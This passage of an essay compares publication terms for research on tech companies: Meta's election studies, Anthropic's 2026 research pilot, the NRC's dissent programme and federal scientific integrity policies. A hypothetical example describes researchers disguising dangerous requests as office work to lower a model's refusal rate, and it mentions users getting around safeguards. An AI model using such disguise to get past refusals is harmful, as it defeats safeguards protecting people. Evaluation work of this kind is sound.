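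Meta also influenced which papers came first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments that changed what users saw, which they thought least likely to show large effects. These were also the quickest to analyse, which is an innocent reason to start with them. The first four papers came out in July 2023, and many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for political polarisation. Wagner and *Science* both thought Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, went too far in his statement about the findings. Other papers took much longer. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) released one in May 2025, more than four years after the election.

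Wagner found that Meta mostly kept its promises, and he did not accuse it of changing a result, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views*. The academics' final say over their papers was therefore worth having. But the six terms mainly help once researchers have something to publish. An agreement with outsiders also has to specify who can see the data, who chooses the questions, and which results come first.

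### Anthropic's pilot

In spring 2026 Anthropic ran a pilot programme that let research groups at Stanford and Oxford, and the evaluator METR, design their own studies of how people use Claude, each covering about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). The contracts limited Anthropic's review to a nearly closed list of subjects: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The researchers are free to publish findings that are inconvenient for the company.

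Anthropic seems to have interpreted privacy and misuse narrowly. The researchers never saw the conversations. Claude answered their questions about each one, and they received only the grouped answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that an unflattering finding, such as many users asking how to cheat on their partners, is not a privacy harm. Anthropic left in most of the categories that described misuse, and removed or edited those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. The removed or edited categories made up less than 5 percent of the conversations in each study, and Anthropic gave the researchers a reason each time.

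"Confidential information" could extend much further, because companies often define it as anything they have not made public. That would cover every result of a study of private data until someone publishes it. Anthropic summarised its agreements without printing their text, so outsiders can't check whether the definition exempts results. The company has used confidentiality broadly before. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, it at first made users of Claude Mythos Preview, a model available to about 50 selected organisations, sign agreements that prevented them from sharing findings. It later relaxed this restriction. A safer clause would list the protected secrets, such as training methods and customers' names, and state that a study's results are never confidential.

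"Accuracy" has the same weakness as Google's appeals to quality, because a company can present almost any disagreement about method as a complaint about accuracy. When Anthropic reviewed the partners' drafts, it asked only for corrections to how they described its research tool. But before sharing the data, it had removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had made them misleading. It may well have been right, but the researchers could not read the conversations to check, and Anthropic left this question out of the percentages it published. A narrower rule would let the company correct statements about how its systems work and attach a written reply to anything else it disputes.

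The pilot has not yet produced a result that would test these terms. Stanford's group found that over half of the conversations involved people handing Claude consequential work, and METR's early results suggest that newer models save more time. Anthropic also chose partners it already knew and trusted. Its Societal Impacts research team, not the people who sell Claude, made the final decision on what data to share. Anthropic described no deadline for its own review and no appeal process.

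### Dissent inside a nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has given its employees a right to dissent that includes more of the six terms. Any employee or contractor can file a Differing Professional Opinion against a position the agency has adopted.

Under the procedure described by NRC (2023), employees can write their objection during working hours and suggest reviewers. A panel of experts then examines the objection. It usually has three members, normally including one from the employee's list. Panel members should not have authority over the employee and, as far as possible, should not have helped form the disputed position. They should not consider the employee's motives or qualifications.

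The panel is independent, but it only makes recommendations. The decision normally falls to the head of the office that produced the disputed document, who is not independent. Employees can appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners. In 2023 the agency aimed to decide within 135 working days, and within another 77 on appeal, but a missed deadline did not count as agreement. Once the case is closed, the employee can ask the agency to publish the file, and management decides how much to release. This is the closest the programme comes to public dissent. An AI researcher with the same option could put a reasoned objection to a launch on the public record, though perhaps only after the launch.

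Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reported that staff used the programme, together with a companion procedure for draft decisions, about ten times a year or less. The low number is hard to interpret. Harrison's *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (2018) pointed out that filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, since staff may be settling disagreements informally or may be afraid to file.

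Harrison also found that the agency's records confirmed complaints about delay. In March 2026 the NRC cut its target time for a Differing Professional Opinion to between 11 and 21 working days, and began ranking objections by their importance for safety. A faster answer helps someone who objects to an imminent decision, but a hard technical dispute may now get less attention, since the panel alone previously had 75 working days to write its report. Whoever ranks an objection also largely determines how carefully it is examined.

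The evidence on reprisals is worrying but thin. NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) describes a 2015 survey in which about 62 percent of employees were willing to use the two procedures. About 15 percent were not, and 82 percent of those feared negative consequences. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that, among surveyed people who had filed objections, three-quarters said they received poor performance reviews afterwards and 63 percent felt excluded from work activities.

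These surveys of past objectors were small. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, inferred from the percentages that one survey had nine respondents. The agency had blacked out the figures, saying they could be used to identify people. Its inspector general confirmed in a 2010 audit that several employees had received lower ratings after objecting, but could not establish that the objection was the reason.

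Employees filed only about five formal complaints of reprisal in three years, though no office kept a complete count. The NRC's study suggested that employees may have doubted the process was independent, since a complaint could end up with the managers accused in it. The agency's rules mention another remedy, a complaint under a nuclear whistleblower law, but the study cited Labor Department guidance that the government's legal immunity probably barred the department from investigating such complaints against the NRC. Employees could still use a grievance procedure or go to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects federal whistleblowers.

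### When federal scientists speak for themselves

The NRC programme deals with objections raised inside the agency. Federal scientific integrity policies also cover what scientists say to the public. The Environmental Protection Agency's 2012 policy, for example, recognised scientists' right to express personal views if they made clear they were not speaking for the agency.

In June 2025 more than 170 of the agency's employees signed a public "declaration of dissent" against its leadership. Within days the agency put about 140 employees on leave, and it later fired several. It complained that they had signed as agency employees, with their job titles. The Bell Labs scientists who opposed missile defence in 1986 had avoided this dispute by listing their employers "for identification purposes only". A speaking policy could prevent it by specifying acceptable wording and promising that nobody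 who uses that wording will be disciplined for giving a job title.

Integrity policies have also lacked penalties for managers who break them. In 2019 the leadership of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration publicly disowned its forecasters after they contradicted President Trump about a hurricane's path. An investigation found that the acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated the agency's integrity policy. He kept his post, and in 2025 he became head of the agency. Those in charge can also easily change a policy. In May 2025, an executive order told agencies to go back to the integrity policies of January 2021.

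The Constitution limits how far the government can punish federal employees for speaking as citizens on matters of public concern, although courts weigh the employee's right to speak against the agency's need to function. Company researchers lack this protection.

### One paper under four sets of terms

Suppose a company reports that its model refused 99 percent of the dangerous requests in a safety test. A researcher disguises the same requests as ordinary office work and finds that the model refuses only 80 percent. The researcher writes a paper concluding that the test overstates the model's safety, and submits a draft to the company on March 1. The company plans to launch its next model on June 1 and is relying on the same test.

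| Terms | Earliest guaranteed date | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended reputational review | None | Refuse the paper or soften it for any reason |
| Six-month embargo | September 1, if the company approves the paper | Reject it under its ordinary review |
| Clinical-trial agreement with a 60-day limit | April 30 | Remove confidential information |
| Anthropic's pilot terms | None | Object over privacy, misuse, confidential information or accuracy |

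An open-ended reputational review lets a company hold up a paper without claiming that it is wrong. A manager can call the timing unhelpful, ask for a more positive tone, and ask again when the next draft arrives. The paper may never be published, even if the company never issues a refusal that the researcher could appeal.

An embargo like DeepMind's would delay the paper until three months after the launch. By then the company may have changed its test and can call the result out of date. Customers will have chosen the model because of the 99 percent figure.

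The drug-trial agreement works best in this case. The researcher can release the paper on April 30, a month before the launch, even if the company has not replied. Some agreements give the sponsor extra time to file a patent, but this paper contains nothing to patent. The company could still make the researcher leave out the test questions if they are confidential, which would make the result harder for readers to check. As Betty Dong found, a right to publish may be of little use if the company threatens to sue and nobody will pay for the defence.

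Anthropic's pilot covered records of how people use Claude, not safety tests, but its terms would also fit a paper about a safety test. The company could not refuse the paper for being embarrassing. It could argue that the test is confidential, or that the conclusion is inaccurate because disguised requests are an unfair comparison. Without a deadline, that argument could continue past June 1. The paper would probably appear in some form, but nobody could tell the researcher when. If the company combined the pilot's grounds for refusal with the drug trial's deadline, it would have to make a specific objection by April 30 or allow publication.

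### What companies have reason to protect

Trade-secret law gives companies a good reason to review papers, because it protects only information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A closed list still allows companies to protect their secrets if it lets them delete the secret and leave the finding. Treating silence as consent is riskier, because a company cannot take back a secret that a busy reviewer misses. But the company can reduce that risk by hiring enough reviewers, whereas the author can do nothing about a slow review.

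The risk of misuse sometimes justifies a delay, for instance to repair a model's safeguards before a paper explains how to get around them. The company therefore needs to be able to extend the deadline, provided it gives a written reason and a final date. It doesn't need to hide that the safeguards failed. Anthropic made a similar distinction in its pilot when it removed users' methods but left in most descriptions of what they had attempted.

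American rules also restrict publicly traded companies from giving selected investors news that could affect the share price before everyone else gets it. Publishing a paper openly gives everyone the news at once, and a few days' notice would let the company's lawyers prepare an announcement. Securities law is a poor reason to suppress the paper altogether, because a company that has advertised its 99 percent figure to investors may mislead them by hiding evidence that the figure is wrong.

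Colleagues' trust is the hardest of these concerns to address in a contract. A contract can ban retaliation such as exclusion from meetings and projects, but it can't make colleagues confide in someone they no longer trust. People share unfinished results and private doubts more readily if they don't expect to read about them online. The NRC asks employees to avoid naming individuals in their objections, and it restricts who can see the documents while a case is open. An AI company could likewise protect drafts, private messages and the names of junior staff, while leaving researchers free to state their own conclusions.

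A company can accept an independent decision-maker, an appeal and annual counts of refusals and still address all of these concerns, provided that everyone involved follows the same confidentiality rules. The concerns therefore don't justify rejecting these terms, and a company that rejects them most likely wants to keep the power to refuse papers that make it look bad.

### Outsiders have better terms than employees

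Stanford's researchers will keep their salaries if Anthropic dislikes their paper. The most the company can easily do is decline to work with them again, although that is a real threat to a group that depends on its data. An employee whose papers could be refused only on the same closed list of grounds would be much less secure, because the company also controls the employee's pay, promotion and job. No AI company is known to have publicly promised its own researchers such a limit. Even Joe Carlsmith, who negotiated his terms before joining Anthropic, needs its approval to write about his work there.

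Employees usually know more than outside researchers, however. The academics in Meta's study had to guess which data to ask for, while Meta's researchers already knew what existed. Wagner suggested regulations to protect researchers at social media companies who share data and speak openly about how those companies work. Joint papers might achieve part of this without a new law. If an outside lead author had the final say, as in Meta's study, the company could not quietly rewrite the conclusions. Employees who contributed would still need protection against retaliation, because the outsider's contract would not cover them.
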